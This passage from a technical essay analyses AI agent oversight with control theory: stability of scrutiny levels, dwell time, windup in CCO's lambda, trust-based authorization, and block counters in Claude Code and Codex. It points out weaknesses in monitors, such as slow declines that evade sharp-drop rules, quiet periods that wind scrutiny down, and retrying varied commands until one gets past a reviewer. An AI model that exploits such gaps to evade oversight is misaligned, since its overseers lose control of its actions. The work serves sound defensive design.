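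In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the evidence matters. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts, and gives a summary to a model that decides whether to keep the result. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool with hidden harmful code, and on 102 "safe twins" with the same command but a harmless tool.

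When the reviewing model saw only the conversation and the command, it was strict but could not tell the dangerous tasks from their safe twins. Harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. With the summary of effects, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. In a separate comparison inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harm on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 62.7% may not apply to Anthropic's own version.

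Better evidence helps some reviewers more than others. With a weaker model as the reviewer, the summary cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Caper also has to keep the command's effects inside the copy, because it cannot take back a message once it has been sent. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the copy and could delay the damage until after approval.

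### A trial that would settle the matter

It is not known whether people catch more harm than the classifier when they own the code and face realistic decisions. Researchers could test this by recruiting developers working on their own projects and randomly assigning each session to one of four arrangements: manual approval throughout, the classifier alone, the classifier with the current fallback, or the classifier with a stop instead of the fallback. As in Anthropic's trial, they would occasionally change the text of a prompt so that nothing dangerous could run.

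Three changes to the original design would matter most. The planted commands should include both flagrant ones and ambiguous ones like those in AmPermBench, and each should be paired with a similar safe command to measure false alarms as well as catches. The researchers should randomise how many prompts a user sees before the planted one, to separate the effect of fatigue from the habits of people who click quickly. Some planted commands should come straight after three blocks, to test whether those blocks make users more alert.

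The alertness test alone would be feasible. If a run of blocks raised users' catch rate from 17% to 30%, a study with about 170 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. But a 30% catch rate would not justify the fallback for flagrant commands, because users would have to match the classifier's 89%. For ambiguous commands, they would have to beat only about 30%, the classifier's catch rate on the AmPermBench actions it reviewed. A fallback that asked users what they had authorised and kept flagrant commands blocked could therefore be better than either the present rule or a complete stop.

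## Can changing the scrutiny level make the system unstable?

Even if a stricter setting catches more harm, an overseer can lose the benefit by changing settings at the wrong times. The simplest cause is delayed reporting, because the overseer then responds to a problem that has since grown or shrunk.

### Acting on old reports

Take again the overseer that reviews a random share of a coding agent's 1,000 daily actions and resets the share each evening. With ten harmful actions a day and a catch rate of 80%, each extra percentage point of review stops 0.08 harmful actions a day. Let e be the error, meaning the number of harmful actions that get through minus the target of four. If reports arrive d days late, the error follows

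e(t+1) = e(t) - K e(t-d).

Here K is the gain of the whole loop. It equals 0.08 times the number of percentage points the overseer adds for each harmful action above the target.

With no lag, each day's error is 1 - K times the previous day's, so errors die out if K is between 0 and 2. The earlier rule that added five points has a K of 0.4 and settled, while the one that added thirty has a K of 2.4 and kept swinging. With a lag, K still has to be positive, but the upper limit falls:

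K < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

At this limit, a wave repeats forever without growing or shrinking. Such a wave can be written as e(t) = z^t, where z = cos θ + i sin θ and θ is the angle the wave advances each day. Substituting this into the equation gives K = z^d(1 - z). Because K is a real number, the angles of z^d and 1 - z have to cancel, which first happens at θ = π/(2d+1). At that angle, the size of 1 - z, which is 2sin(θ/2), equals the limit above. One full wave takes 2π/θ = 4d + 2 days.

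| Reporting lag (days) | Limit on K | Limit in points per harmful action | Length of a cycle at the limit (days) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 4.3 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 122 |

A four-day lag is enough to destabilise the five-point rule. If extra review does more harm than good because reviewers are tired, K is negative and the error grows at any lag, including zero.

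#### One cycle by hand

Suppose the lag is one day and the overseer adds or removes 12.5 points per harmful action, which puts K exactly at its limit of 1. The first report arrives on the evening of day 2.

| Day | Share reviewed | Harmful actions that get through | Count reported that evening | Change for the next day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 6 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 6 (day 1) | +25 points |
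| 3 | 75% | 4 | 6 (day 2) | +25 points |
| 4 | 100% | 2 | 4 (day 3) | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 2 (day 4) | -25 points |
| 6 | 75% | 4 | 2 (day 5) | -25 points |
| 7 | 50% | 6 | 4 (day 6) | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 6 | 6 (day 7) | +25 points |

On day 3 scrutiny is at the right level, but that evening's report covers day 2, so the overseer raises it again. Scrutiny is then too high for two days. On day 6 it is back at the right level, but the overseer keeps lowering it, and it is too low for the next two days. An outsider would think the overseer had panicked and then become complacent, though it applied the same sensible rule every evening.

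Over the full cycle, an average of four harmful actions a day get through, which is exactly the target. A rule can therefore satisfy a limit on long-run average harm, such as the one Overman and Bayati prove for CCO, while swinging like this indefinitely. But the swings mean the review team needs enough people for 1,000 reviews on the busiest days, when a steady 750 would have given the same average harm. If the company hires for 750, reviewers are overloaded during each crackdown and their catch rate may fall.

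If K is above the limit, each swing is larger than the last until the share reaches 0% or 100%. The swings last longer if the integrator keeps accumulating error while the share is stuck there. If K is just below the limit, the swings fade slowly, and every unlucky day starts a new one. To avoid overshoot altogether, K must be at most d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), which is 0.25 for a lag of one day and 0.035 for a lag of ten. With the ten-day lag, the overseer could add less than half a point per harmful action and would need about 25 days to halve the excess after a sudden rise in harm.

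### Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly

The cycle in the example arises largely because the overseer relaxes scrutiny as fast as it tightens it. If the overseer still added 12.5 points for each harmful action above the target but removed only a quarter as many for each one below it, days 1 to 5 would be unchanged. The share of actions reviewed would then fall to 94% on day 6, 88% on day 7 and 83% on day 8, and approach 75% without dropping below it. There would be a single period of heavy review instead of an endless cycle, and it would take about 1,000 reviews in total beyond the steady level of 750 a day.

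This supports restricting how scrutiny falls, although the restriction here only limits how fast it falls and needs no human decision. With this limit, random variation makes the overseer review more actions than the example suggests. An unlucky day raises the share reviewed four times as much as an equally lucky day lowers it, so on average the overseer reviews more than 75% of actions and lets through less harm than it was willing to tolerate.

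### Switching before a setting has worked

The equation for e describes scrutiny that the overseer adjusts continuously. Many schemes instead have a few distinct settings, such as automatic and manual approval. Switching among them can cause instability even if each setting works on its own and every report arrives without delay.

Suppose unsafe changes can sit in source files or in scheduled jobs. Under setting A, the overseer checks the files and removes the unsafe ones, but meanwhile each unsafe job runs once and writes two unsafe files. Under setting B, the overseer checks the jobs and removes the unsafe ones, but each unsafe file goes into a build that replaces it with two unsafe jobs. If x is the number of unsafe files and y the number of unsafe jobs, the settings multiply the pair (x, y) by the matrices

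A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

A turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and B turns it into (0, 2x). Holding either setting for two steps always leads to (0, 0). For example, with one unsafe job at the start, A produces two unsafe files in the first step and removes them in the second. But if the overseer alternates between A and B, A produces two unsafe files, B turns them into four unsafe jobs, and A turns those into eight unsafe files. After ten steps there are 1,024 unsafe changes.

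Every inspection in that sequence comes back clean because the problem is always in whichever place, files or jobs, the overseer is not checking. A rule that moved the checks elsewhere after each clean inspection would produce exactly this alternation. Starting with B would have removed the first job immediately, so the danger depends on timing, and testing A and B separately would not reveal it.

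### Dwell time

Holding each setting for a minimum time, which engineers call a dwell time, solves the problem in the example if that minimum is at least two steps. The dwell time needed depends on how quickly each setting reduces excess harm and how much a switch can increase it. Suppose excess harm shrinks by 10% a day under any fixed setting and a switch can at most double it. Halving the excess takes 6.6 days, so it shrinks overall as long as switches are further apart than that.

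The gaps don't all have to be that long. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, allow any pattern in which the number of switches during a period of length T is at most

N₀ + T/τ.

The average dwell time is τ, and N₀ allows bursts of switching. With an N₀ of 3 and a τ of seven days, an overseer could switch three times in one afternoon, but no more than seven times in 30 days. Hespanha and Morse prove that if every setting of a linear system is stable by some common margin, a long enough τ makes the whole system stable, whatever N₀ is. The theorem gives no general formula for how long τ must be.

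Allowing bursts of changes matters for oversight because a strict minimum time between changes can keep the overseer at the wrong scrutiny level. Hespanha and Morse note that in a nonlinear system, keeping the same controller for a fixed time may let the state grow without bound before the time is up. An overseer that relaxed scrutiny on Monday and had to wait a week before tightening it could not respond with more scrutiny if an agent began deleting production data on Tuesday.

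*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book by an IBM architect, proposes a way around this. Changes that give agents more freedom must wait for the dwell time, while restrictions take effect at once. With two settings, this also limits how often the overseer can tighten, since it must relax before tightening again. However, the overseer can tighten once for every relaxation, so the average time between switches may be only half the dwell time. An overseer that needs an average of 6.6 days between switches should therefore wait at least 13.2 days between relaxations.

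### Hysteresis

Hysteresis spaces out switches without a timer. Suppose the overseer switches to strict review when a risk score rises above 60 and back to lenient review when it falls below 40. If the score can move by at most five points a day, switches are at least four days apart, because the score has to cross the 20-point gap. A single threshold at 50 would let the overseer switch every day as the score moved between 49 and 51. To guarantee 6.6 days between switches, the thresholds would have to be 33 points apart.

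Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove the general version, that the time between switches is at least the width of the gap divided by the score's maximum rate of change. The proof assumes that the score changes continuously, but many risk scores jump. One serious incident could raise a score from 35 to 90 at once. Hysteresis alone wouldn't delay that switch, which helps when the incident is real but also lets a false alarm trigger needless scrutiny.

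Hespanha and Morse analyse a different kind of hysteresis, for a supervisor that chooses among m controllers by their recent errors. It switches only when the current controller's error score is at least 1 + h times the lowest one. If the supervisor forgets old errors at a rate r, the average dwell time is

ln(1 + h)/(2rm).

Goujon calculates a dwell time of about 12 seconds for eight settings, a 10% margin and a forgetting rate of 0.0005 per second. Because of the logarithm, widening the margin lengthens the dwell time less and less. Raising it to five minutes, the top of the range Goujon suggests for finance, would take a margin of about 1,000%, unless the supervisor also had a lower forgetting rate or fewer settings. Goujon acknowledges that the formula's assumptions have not been established for AI agents and treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

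### Schedules that move too fast

A gain schedule can change its settings continuously, so there may be no separate switches to count. Shamma and Athans explain how it can still fail in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*. A disturbance in a stable system eventually dies out, but it may grow first. If the setting keeps changing at the right pace, the disturbance can keep growing.

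In one example, the state is a point on a plane. Under any fixed setting, the point ends up at the centre, but it moves outward along the way whenever it lies in certain directions from the centre. If the setting changes so that these directions rotate at the same speed as the point, the point always lies in one of them and keeps moving outward. With the example's parameter at 1.5, the point's distance from the centre shrinks in the long run by 22% per unit of time if the setting is fixed and grows by 65% if it rotates.

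Their resonant example is a damped Mathieu equation, which describes something like a weight bouncing on a spring whose stiffness changes:

y″ + 0.2y′ + (k + 3.2cos 2t)y = 0.

Here y is the weight's position, 0.2 represents friction and k is the average stiffness. When k is 4.36, the stiffness varies between 1.16 and 7.56. If it were fixed at any value in that range, friction would bring the weight to rest, and the bounces would shrink by 27% in the time one stiffness cycle takes. But the stiffness varies at nearly the same rhythm as the weight bounces, so the changing spring adds more energy than friction removes, and the bounces grow by about 14% per cycle. Shamma and Athans include the equation partly to show that instability depends on timing, since the same variation does no harm for other values of k.

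They also prove how slowly the setting has to change to rule this out. Suppose that under every fixed setting a disturbance grows to at most m times its original size and decays at rate λ. The system is stable if its dynamics change no faster than

λ²/(4m ln m).

The lenient and strict settings may therefore be far apart, provided the overseer moves between them gradually. The speed limit quadruples if disturbances die out twice as fast. It rises about thirteenfold if disturbances temporarily grow by at most 10% instead of doubling. If disturbances never grow at all, m is 1 and the setting can change at any speed. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a faster schedule may also work.

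They also warn that two controllers can behave identically at every fixed setting but differently while the setting changes, because they store different internal quantities. An overseer that clears its queue of pending approvals when it changes modes could behave differently from one that keeps the queue, even if both give the same results when each mode is tested separately.

#### When the signal comes from the system itself

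The designer has more to analyse when the scrutiny level affects the signal used to set it, such as an agent's recent behaviour. *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems* (Shamma and Athans, 1988) examines controllers that choose their settings based on the output of the system they control. The equations then contain terms that are absent when the designer analyses each setting on its own. The paper's guarantees require the signal to vary slowly and to capture the system's main nonlinearities, meaning the conditions that change how the system responds.

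Suppose an agent responds to a block by trying an unfamiliar command. That raises its risk score, which makes the setting even stricter. This can happen even if neither the strict nor the lenient setting is faulty. A filter like the one jet engine designers put on fan speed would keep a few odd commands from changing the setting, but it would also add delay, so the loop would become unstable at a lower gain.

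Claude Code's fallback to manual approval is another switch that depends on the agent's own actions. If approving one action turns auto mode back on, an agent that keeps retrying could make a session cycle repeatedly between three blocks and one prompt. This isn't necessarily unstable, since the blocked commands do no harm. But measuring the classifier's and the user's catch rates separately would not show how such a session ends.

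### The Basel leverage cycle

The most developed model of how a rule tied to measured risk can create swings comes from banking. Under Basel II, an international standard for bank capital, the amount a bank can borrow depends on the estimated risk of its assets. Banks can therefore borrow more when markets are quiet, much as overseers can review an AI less closely during a month with few problems.

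Suppose a bank owns assets worth 60, funded by 50 of debt and 10 of its own capital. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 6. If prices fall by 5%, its assets are worth 57 and its capital is 7. To return to a leverage of 6, it has to sell 15, leaving assets of 42. If the fall also raises measured risk and the leverage limit drops to 5, it has to sell 22. Those sales lower prices again, which raises measured risk further.

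*Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) simulated one large bank that follows such a rule and one fund that buys when prices are low. The bank estimates risk from a moving average that covers roughly the past two years. Without outside shocks, prices and borrowing rose slowly and then crashed, in a cycle of about 15 years. With random shocks, the cycle took about 10 years.

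The crashes come after the calmest periods because the rule's gain is highest then. The borrowing limit is roughly inversely proportional to volatility, a measure of how much prices move, so a rise in volatility from 1% to 2% halves the limit, while a rise from 10% to 11% lowers it by only 9%. An overseer that set scrutiny in proportion to the logarithm of its risk estimate would have the same weakness, because a rise from 1 to 2 harmful actions in 10,000 would change scrutiny as much as a rise from 100 to 200.

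The model's resemblance to the 2008 financial crisis is weak evidence that the rules caused the crisis. Aymanns and colleagues chose the model's parameters partly to produce a cycle of about ten years and make prices fall by half. Even so, the bank's leverage was around 6, while about 20 is typical. They call the result "suggestive" and say they are not claiming it explains the crisis.

The cycle disappears if the bank is too small to affect prices, because its rule then has no influence on the risk it measures. In that case, the best policy was to adjust leverage closely to measured risk, as Basel II does. When the bank was about a tenth the size of the fund, a much weaker response was best, and at about a quarter it was best to keep leverage nearly constant. By analogy, scrutiny can follow a risk estimate closely if the estimate reflects outside events, such as a new kind of attack, but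 should respond less if the estimate mostly reflects the overseer's own recent decisions.

Slower adjustment also made the simulated market much more stable, even when only the reduction in borrowing was slower. The case for tightening quickly and relaxing slowly depends on tightening reducing risk. More review does this in the coding example by lowering the number of harmful actions, but when the bank tightens, its sales raise measured risk. An overseer resembles the bank if its reviewers are overloaded or if blocked agents turn to more unusual commands. Quick tightening could then set off more tightening, and a pause or a hard denial might be safer than another increase in review.

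An earlier model in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) produced similar crashes, which a fixed limit on leverage could control. The equivalent in oversight is a minimum level of scrutiny, so that scrutiny doesn't have to rise as far when harm returns after a quiet period.

### Switching theory applied to AI agents

Eslami and Yu extend the theory to AI agents that run physical equipment and can change its controllers while it operates. They treat stability as a budget. In a simplified form, the system is stable if

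γ > a + βD + (ln ν)/τ,

where γ is how fast disturbances decay under a fixed controller. On the right, a is the cost of the agent adjusting its own parameters, βD is the cost of a total delay D, and the last term is the cost of switching every τ seconds when each switch can multiply the disturbance by ν. An agent that reasons for longer before acting has to switch less often to stay within the same budget. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, had earlier proved a related condition for linear systems, with an upper limit on the delays and a lower limit on the average dwell time.

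Eslami and Yu tested the budget only in simulations of systems with two main variables and no language model. The formula gives a minimum of 1.3 seconds between switches when γ is 0.609 per second, ν is 2.2, and there is no delay or adjustment. With their β of 2.5, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises this minimum to 2.2 seconds. For the simulation without delay, they report the actual boundary as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. If the higher figure is right, the system was unstable at some settings that satisfy the formula, perhaps because they only estimated the constants.

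Eslami and Yu's test of the whole budget is less demanding. The stable case was well within the budget and the unstable case exceeded it more than eightfold, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the formula is near the limit. They also acknowledge that the constants may be hard to determine for a language model. For example, an overseer would need to know how much a switch from automatic to manual approval can immediately increase harm.

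Goujon describes how several agents could destabilise one another. One agent mistakes a surge of legitimate website visitors for an attack and blocks them. Another sees the traffic fall and shuts down servers. When the first agent lets the visitors back in, too few servers are left to handle them. Each agent responds reasonably to what it can see, as the overseer does in the example of late reports. The failure is plausible, but the book gives no measurements of how often it happens.

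Goujon also warns that "Governance itself can oscillate" if the people who write the agents' policies change them too often. As a safeguard, Goujon proposes tracking how well the system keeps to its average dwell time, with a design goal of above 98%. This would be easy to measure in any system that records when its settings change.

### What deployment logs could show

To find out whether its oversight oscillates in practice, a company would need to record the date and trigger of every change in the scrutiny level, and the share of actions reviewed each day. It would also need to record when each harmful action happened and when someone reported it, because the time between the two is the lag. It should count harmful actions in a random sample of constant size, because otherwise the count will rise and fall with the amount of review.

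With these records, the company could estimate K and compare it with the limit for its lag. K is the increase in review per reported harmful action, multiplied by the reduction in harm per extra point of review. The reduction is harder to measure because review usually rises when danger does. Days when review changed for a reason unrelated to danger, such as a reviewer's holiday, would give a more reliable estimate.

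The cycle should also be visible. With a ten-day lag and a gain near the limit, scrutiny would peak about every six weeks, so it would take at least seven months of records to show five peaks. Regular peaks alone would not prove that the rule caused them, since a company that releases software every six weeks might see the same pattern. Comparing teams would help, because if the rule causes the peaks, a team that receives its reports after four days should have a cycle of about 18 days.

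For a tool like Claude Code, the relevant record is much shorter. A log of each session's blocks, prompts and returns to auto mode would show whether sessions switch back and forth, and whether harmful actions cluster just after a switch. The company could halve the gain, or add a dwell time before each relaxation of scrutiny, in a random half of its deployments. If the rule was causing the swings, they should shrink in that half and stay the same in the rest.

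## What should the rule remember?

An overseer that receives late reports responds to conditions that have already passed. This can also happen when reports are prompt, if the overseer's rule relies on a long record of the past, because each new report then has little effect. Windup is the best-studied form of this problem, and a household heater provides a simple example.

### Windup in a heater

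Suppose a controller raises a heater's power by ten percentage points for each hour that a room is one degree too cold, and lowers it at the same rate when the room is too warm. The target is 20°C, and the heater normally runs at 60%. One night someone leaves a window open, and the room stays at 17°C even with the heater at full power. The controller adds 30 points an hour, so after eight hours its total is 300%, although the heater can deliver only 100%.

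In the morning someone closes the window and the room warms up. The total now has to fall by 200 points before the heater starts to turn down. That takes 20 degree-hours of overheating, such as five hours at four degrees too warm.

A rule with no running total would avoid this but leave a lasting error, like the car that climbs a hill slightly too slowly. For the overseer with ten harmful actions a day and a target of four, each percentage point of review stops 0.08 harmful actions. If it reviewed 50% of actions plus five percentage points for each harmful action above the target in the latest count, it would settle at 57% and let through 5.4 harmful actions a day. Åström and Murray (2020) prove in *Feedback Systems* that an integrator, which keeps a running total, always removes such an error if the system settles.

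Testing can easily miss windup. In a car simulation from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2010), a cruise control works on a 4° hill, but on a 4.85° hill the throttle reaches its limit and the controller's accumulated error keeps growing.

### After 2,000 harmless actions

The same can happen to λ, the weight on the overseers' concerns in CCO, the method from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*:

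λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss - α).

Suppose the target α is 5%, the step size η is 0.3, λ starts at zero, and harm stops once λ reaches 1. Each harmless action lowers λ by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. A coding agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and does no harm for two days therefore brings λ down to -30. Each action with a loss of 1 then raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and it has 31 to climb:

31 / 0.285 = 108.8.

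So 109 harmful actions in a row get through before protection returns. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits total harm over the 2,109 actions to 5% of their number plus 1/0.3 + 1, or 109.8. Average harm is 5.2%, and nearly all of it happens at the end.

A milder danger can do more damage in total. If one action in ten were harmful after the quiet period, λ would rise by only 0.015 per action on average, so protection would take about 2,070 actions to return. About 207 of those actions would be harmful.

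Raising the step size η barely helps, because λ then also falls faster during the quiet days. The quiet period accounts for about 105 of the 109 harmful actions (2,000 × 0.05 / 0.95), and that number does not depend on η. A stricter target does help, since with α at 1%, 24 harmful actions would restore protection.

When λ is negative, the overseers' penalty also becomes a bonus, because the system picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times its penalty. In the earlier example, the thorough rewrite had a utility of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.8. If the overseers distrust another patch more, it might have a utility of 0.4 and a penalty of 1.5. The rewrite wins when λ is zero. When λ is -1, the rewrite scores 1.7 and the patch scores 1.9, so the system chooses the patch despite its lower utility and higher penalty. λ reaches -1 after only 67 harmless actions.

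With the clamp that Overman and Bayati used on SWE-bench, λ is still zero after the two quiet days, and four harmful actions then raise it to 1.14.

The clamp also gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem. Because λ never starts a stretch of actions below zero, the limit applies to every stretch and not only to the whole run. Any 100 consecutive actions can include at most nine harmful ones (5 + 4.33, rounded down), whereas without the clamp all 100 could be harmful.

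### Four remedies and their costs

**Clamping** stops the total at a fixed limit. The agent loses some useful work because it cannot save up unused allowance for harm. Average harm may end up well below the target while the agent takes the cautious baseline more often than necessary. The designer also has to know where to set the limit. In the example with three patches, the agent chooses the rewrite at any λ below 0.67, so λ can fall from there to zero without changing that choice. It then takes three harmful actions to bring λ back up to 0.67.

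**Conditional integration** stops adding to the total while the output is at its limit. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, the integral part of the cruise control switches off whenever the throttle saturates. The proportional part, which responds to the current error, can still bring the throttle back from its limit. Copying this directly into CCO would be dangerous because CCO has only the integral part. If all updates stopped when λ reached zero, λ would stay there however much harm occurred. At zero, the rule should skip only updates that would decrease λ.

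A more refined version would skip a decrease whenever the overseers' scores made no difference to the agent's choice. In the example with three patches, λ would then stop falling just below 0.67, and one harmful action would be enough to rule out the rewrite. The drawback is that λ might stay high long after an incident if the agent had only routine tasks that nobody objected to. That may be reasonable, since such tasks provide little evidence about how the agent handles riskier ones.

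**Back-calculation** lets the total pass the limit but pulls it back in proportion to how far it has gone:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss - α) + k(max(0, λ(t)) - λ(t)).

The last term is zero unless λ is negative. In a long quiet period, λ levels off at -1.5 if k is 0.01, and it then takes nine harmful actions to restore protection. If k is 0.1, λ levels off at -0.15 and it takes only four.

For λ alone, a clamp is simpler than back-calculation. Back-calculation is more useful when the limit changes, as when the number of reviewers varies from day to day, because the correction can use the share of actions they actually reviewed. Åström and Murray warn that k must not be too large, because measurement noise can then wrongly reset the total.

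They use the same correction when a person takes over from the controller. Suppose the overseer adds five percentage points of review for each harmful action above the daily target of four, and subtracts five for each one below it. A manager then orders full review for a two-week audit. Only two harmful actions a day get through, so the rule's total falls by ten points a day, from 75% to -65%. When the audit ends, review stops for three days, and 30 harmful actions get through. If the total instead follows the manager's setting during the audit, review starts from 100% afterward and comes down gradually.

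**Gradual forgetting** shrinks the total by a fixed fraction at every step. If λ loses 1% of its value each time, an old result loses half its weight after 69 actions. λ again levels off at -1.5 in a quiet period, and nine harmful actions restore protection. But the rule also discounts past harm. In sustained danger λ has to stay near 1, which takes extra harm to offset the 1% lost at each step. The long-run rate of harm is α plus 0.01 times the average λ divided by η, which is nearly 9% here instead of 5%.

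| Rule | λ after 2,000 harmless actions | Harmful actions in a row before protection returns | Long-run harm in sustained danger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy | -30 | 109 | 5% |
| Clamp at zero | 0 | 4 | 5% |
| Conditional integration, skipping decreases at zero | 0 | 4 | 5% |
| Back-calculation, k = 0.01 | -1.5 | 9 | 5% |
| Forgetting 1% per action | -1.5 | 9 | about 9% |

The limit on harm still holds if the rule discards credit for good behaviour, but not if it discards past harm. This matters when scrutiny is stuck at its maximum. Suppose harmful actions rise from 10 to 40 a day for a month. Full review still misses eight a day, and the total climbs about 600 points above 100%. When harmful actions return to 10 a day, full review misses two a day and the total falls by ten points a day, so the overseer keeps reviewing everything for about two more months.

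Those two months bring average harm back to the target, but they require about 15,000 reviews beyond the usual 750 a day. A company that has promised a customer a yearly limit on harm may need the extra reviews. If the company only wants to match scrutiny to the current danger, they are wasted, and a clamp at 100% would avoid them.

### Authority that outlasts the evidence

A rule can also keep the wrong part of the record. An example is the six-level rule in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, by Ahsan Habib Shihab and colleagues, which lowers an agent's authority only after a sharp drop in its readiness score. They calculate the score as

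0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability - 0.2 × risk.

A drop counts as sharp if it exceeds 0.1 from one reading to the next. The rule raises authority by one level after three readings in a row clearly above the current level's range. Otherwise, the level stays the same.

Shihab and colleagues ran several rules on the same 100 synthetic records, which they generated without a real agent. Each record has 100 readings, in which conditions worsen from reading 40 and start to recover at reading 60. For the 20 readings in between, they counted how often the agent had more authority than its current score justified.

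| How the decline happens | Rule that needs a sharp drop | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 readings | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 readings | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 readings | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

The score falls by about 0.31 in every case. When it falls all at once, the rule cuts authority immediately. When the decline takes ten readings, the largest single drop in any record is 0.094, just too small to trigger a cut, so the agent keeps its authority throughout. In this case the rule does slightly worse than never changing authority, because in a few records it had raised the agent's level before the decline began. The figures are lower for the slowest decline only because the score takes longer to fall below the agent's level.

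The symmetric rule lowers authority by one level after three readings in a row clearly below the current range. It responds to how low the score is, so it works however slowly the score falls. It still leaves the agent with too much authority about half the time, partly because each step down takes three readings.

The sizes of these effects come from one simulated setting, but the failure follows from the algorithm. The rule compares each score only with the previous one, but the authority it granted on old evidence can last indefinitely. A measure of stability would not reveal the problem, because authority stayed the same from one reading to the next more than 99% of the time during the gradual declines.

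#### Same score, different authority

The rule can also treat two agents differently when their current conditions are identical. Suppose two agents both have trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16, which gives each a score of 0.536. On its own, that score corresponds to level 3. If the first agent has worked its way up to level 2, it stays there because it needs a score of 0.55 to rise further. If the second was at level 4 and declined gradually, it stays at level 4 because it never had a sharp drop. The two agents remain two levels apart as long as nothing changes.

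In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the conditions that recurred did so at two or more levels of authority, partly because an agent's level tends to persist through a stretch of similar readings. Even so, an auditor who knew only an agent's current trust, stability and risk could not work out what it was allowed to do.

Some dependence on history is deliberate. With hysteresis thresholds of 40 and 60, a risk score of 50 can lead to strict or lenient review, depending on which threshold the score crossed last. Outside that range, the score alone determines the review. Under Shihab and colleagues' rule, however, history still matters no matter how low the score falls, if it falls gradually. They suggest also cutting authority whenever the score is too low, or letting authority decay during steady periods, but they have tested neither.

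### A count of twenty blocks

Claude Code keeps a record of suspicion by counting blocked actions, and it falls back to manual approval when the count reaches twenty. According to Anthropic's documentation, the count lasts for the whole session and resets only when its own limit triggers the fallback. Harmless actions after a block don't reduce it, however many there are.

At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured, filling the counter takes about 5,000 harmless calls (20 / 0.004), give or take about 1,100 if the false alarms are independent. The agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fill it in five days. Filling it would take longer if the rate applies only to calls that reach the classifier, because file reads and most edits would not count.

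Few sessions are likely to come close to the total number of blocks that triggers the fallback. At Gusto, only about 10% of sessions include even one block. In a long enough session, though, the total may reflect little more than the session's length. The fallback then hands decisions to a user who, judging by Anthropic's trial, is likely to miss flagrant dangers more often than the classifier. If there is no user to ask, the current version skips the blocked action and lets the agent keep working, whereas Anthropic's original design ended the process.

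OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a rule that counts only recent denials. When the coding agent Codex asks to go beyond the limits of its isolated workspace, a second agent reviews the request. The system interrupts Codex's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Even if every denial were a mistake, the chance of ten in a given set of 50 would be less than one in a billion, assuming the mistakes were independent.

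Forgetting old blocks lets more dangerous calls through when an agent misbehaves slowly. Suppose one in every 50 reviewed calls is dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 89% of the dangerous calls and 0.4% of the safe ones. It would then block about 1.1 calls in every 50. A counter that never decays would reach twenty blocks after about 920 calls, by which time about two dangerous calls would have got through. The rolling window would almost never reach ten blocks, so about one dangerous call in every 450 calls would get through for as long as the agent continued.

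A counter could avoid both problems by gradually decreasing. If it dropped by one for every 125 reviewed calls, it would fall twice as fast as false alarms raised it, so it would almost never fill up by mistake. With the slowly misbehaving agent, it would reach twenty after about 1,460 calls, by which time about three dangerous calls would have got through. The designer would need a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate, and a cluster of mistaken blocks could still fill the counter.

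### Judging each action afresh

An overseer that kept no record would have none of these problems. Its protection could not weaken during quiet periods, it would treat two agents in the same situation the same way, and a false alarm would affect only one action. An attacker would also have no reason to behave well for a while to earn lighter scrutiny.

But it would let an agent keep trying. If the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 69% chance of getting at least one through. If the system stops the agent after three blocks in a row, the chance falls to 30%. In practice, a reviewer will probably make the same decision on near-identical commands, so retrying helps most when the agent varies its approach.

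Some harm is also visible only across many actions. Sending one customer's record to an outside address may be routine, but sending 10,000 records one at a time may be a data leak. An overseer that judges each message alone cannot tell the two apart.

Even a fresh judgement usually depends on some record of what the user wants. Claude Code's classifier rereads the conversation at each check and does not store the user's instructions as separate rules. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes to a shared repository until the user lifts the restriction. But Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, so it recommends a hard denial for any restriction that has to last.

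Permissions expire sooner than restrictions. A user's approval of a dangerous action normally covers it once, unless the user says it is a standing permission. This makes sense for the same reason as CCO's clamp. Forgetting a restriction can let harm through, which is worse than having to ask an extra question because a permission was forgotten.

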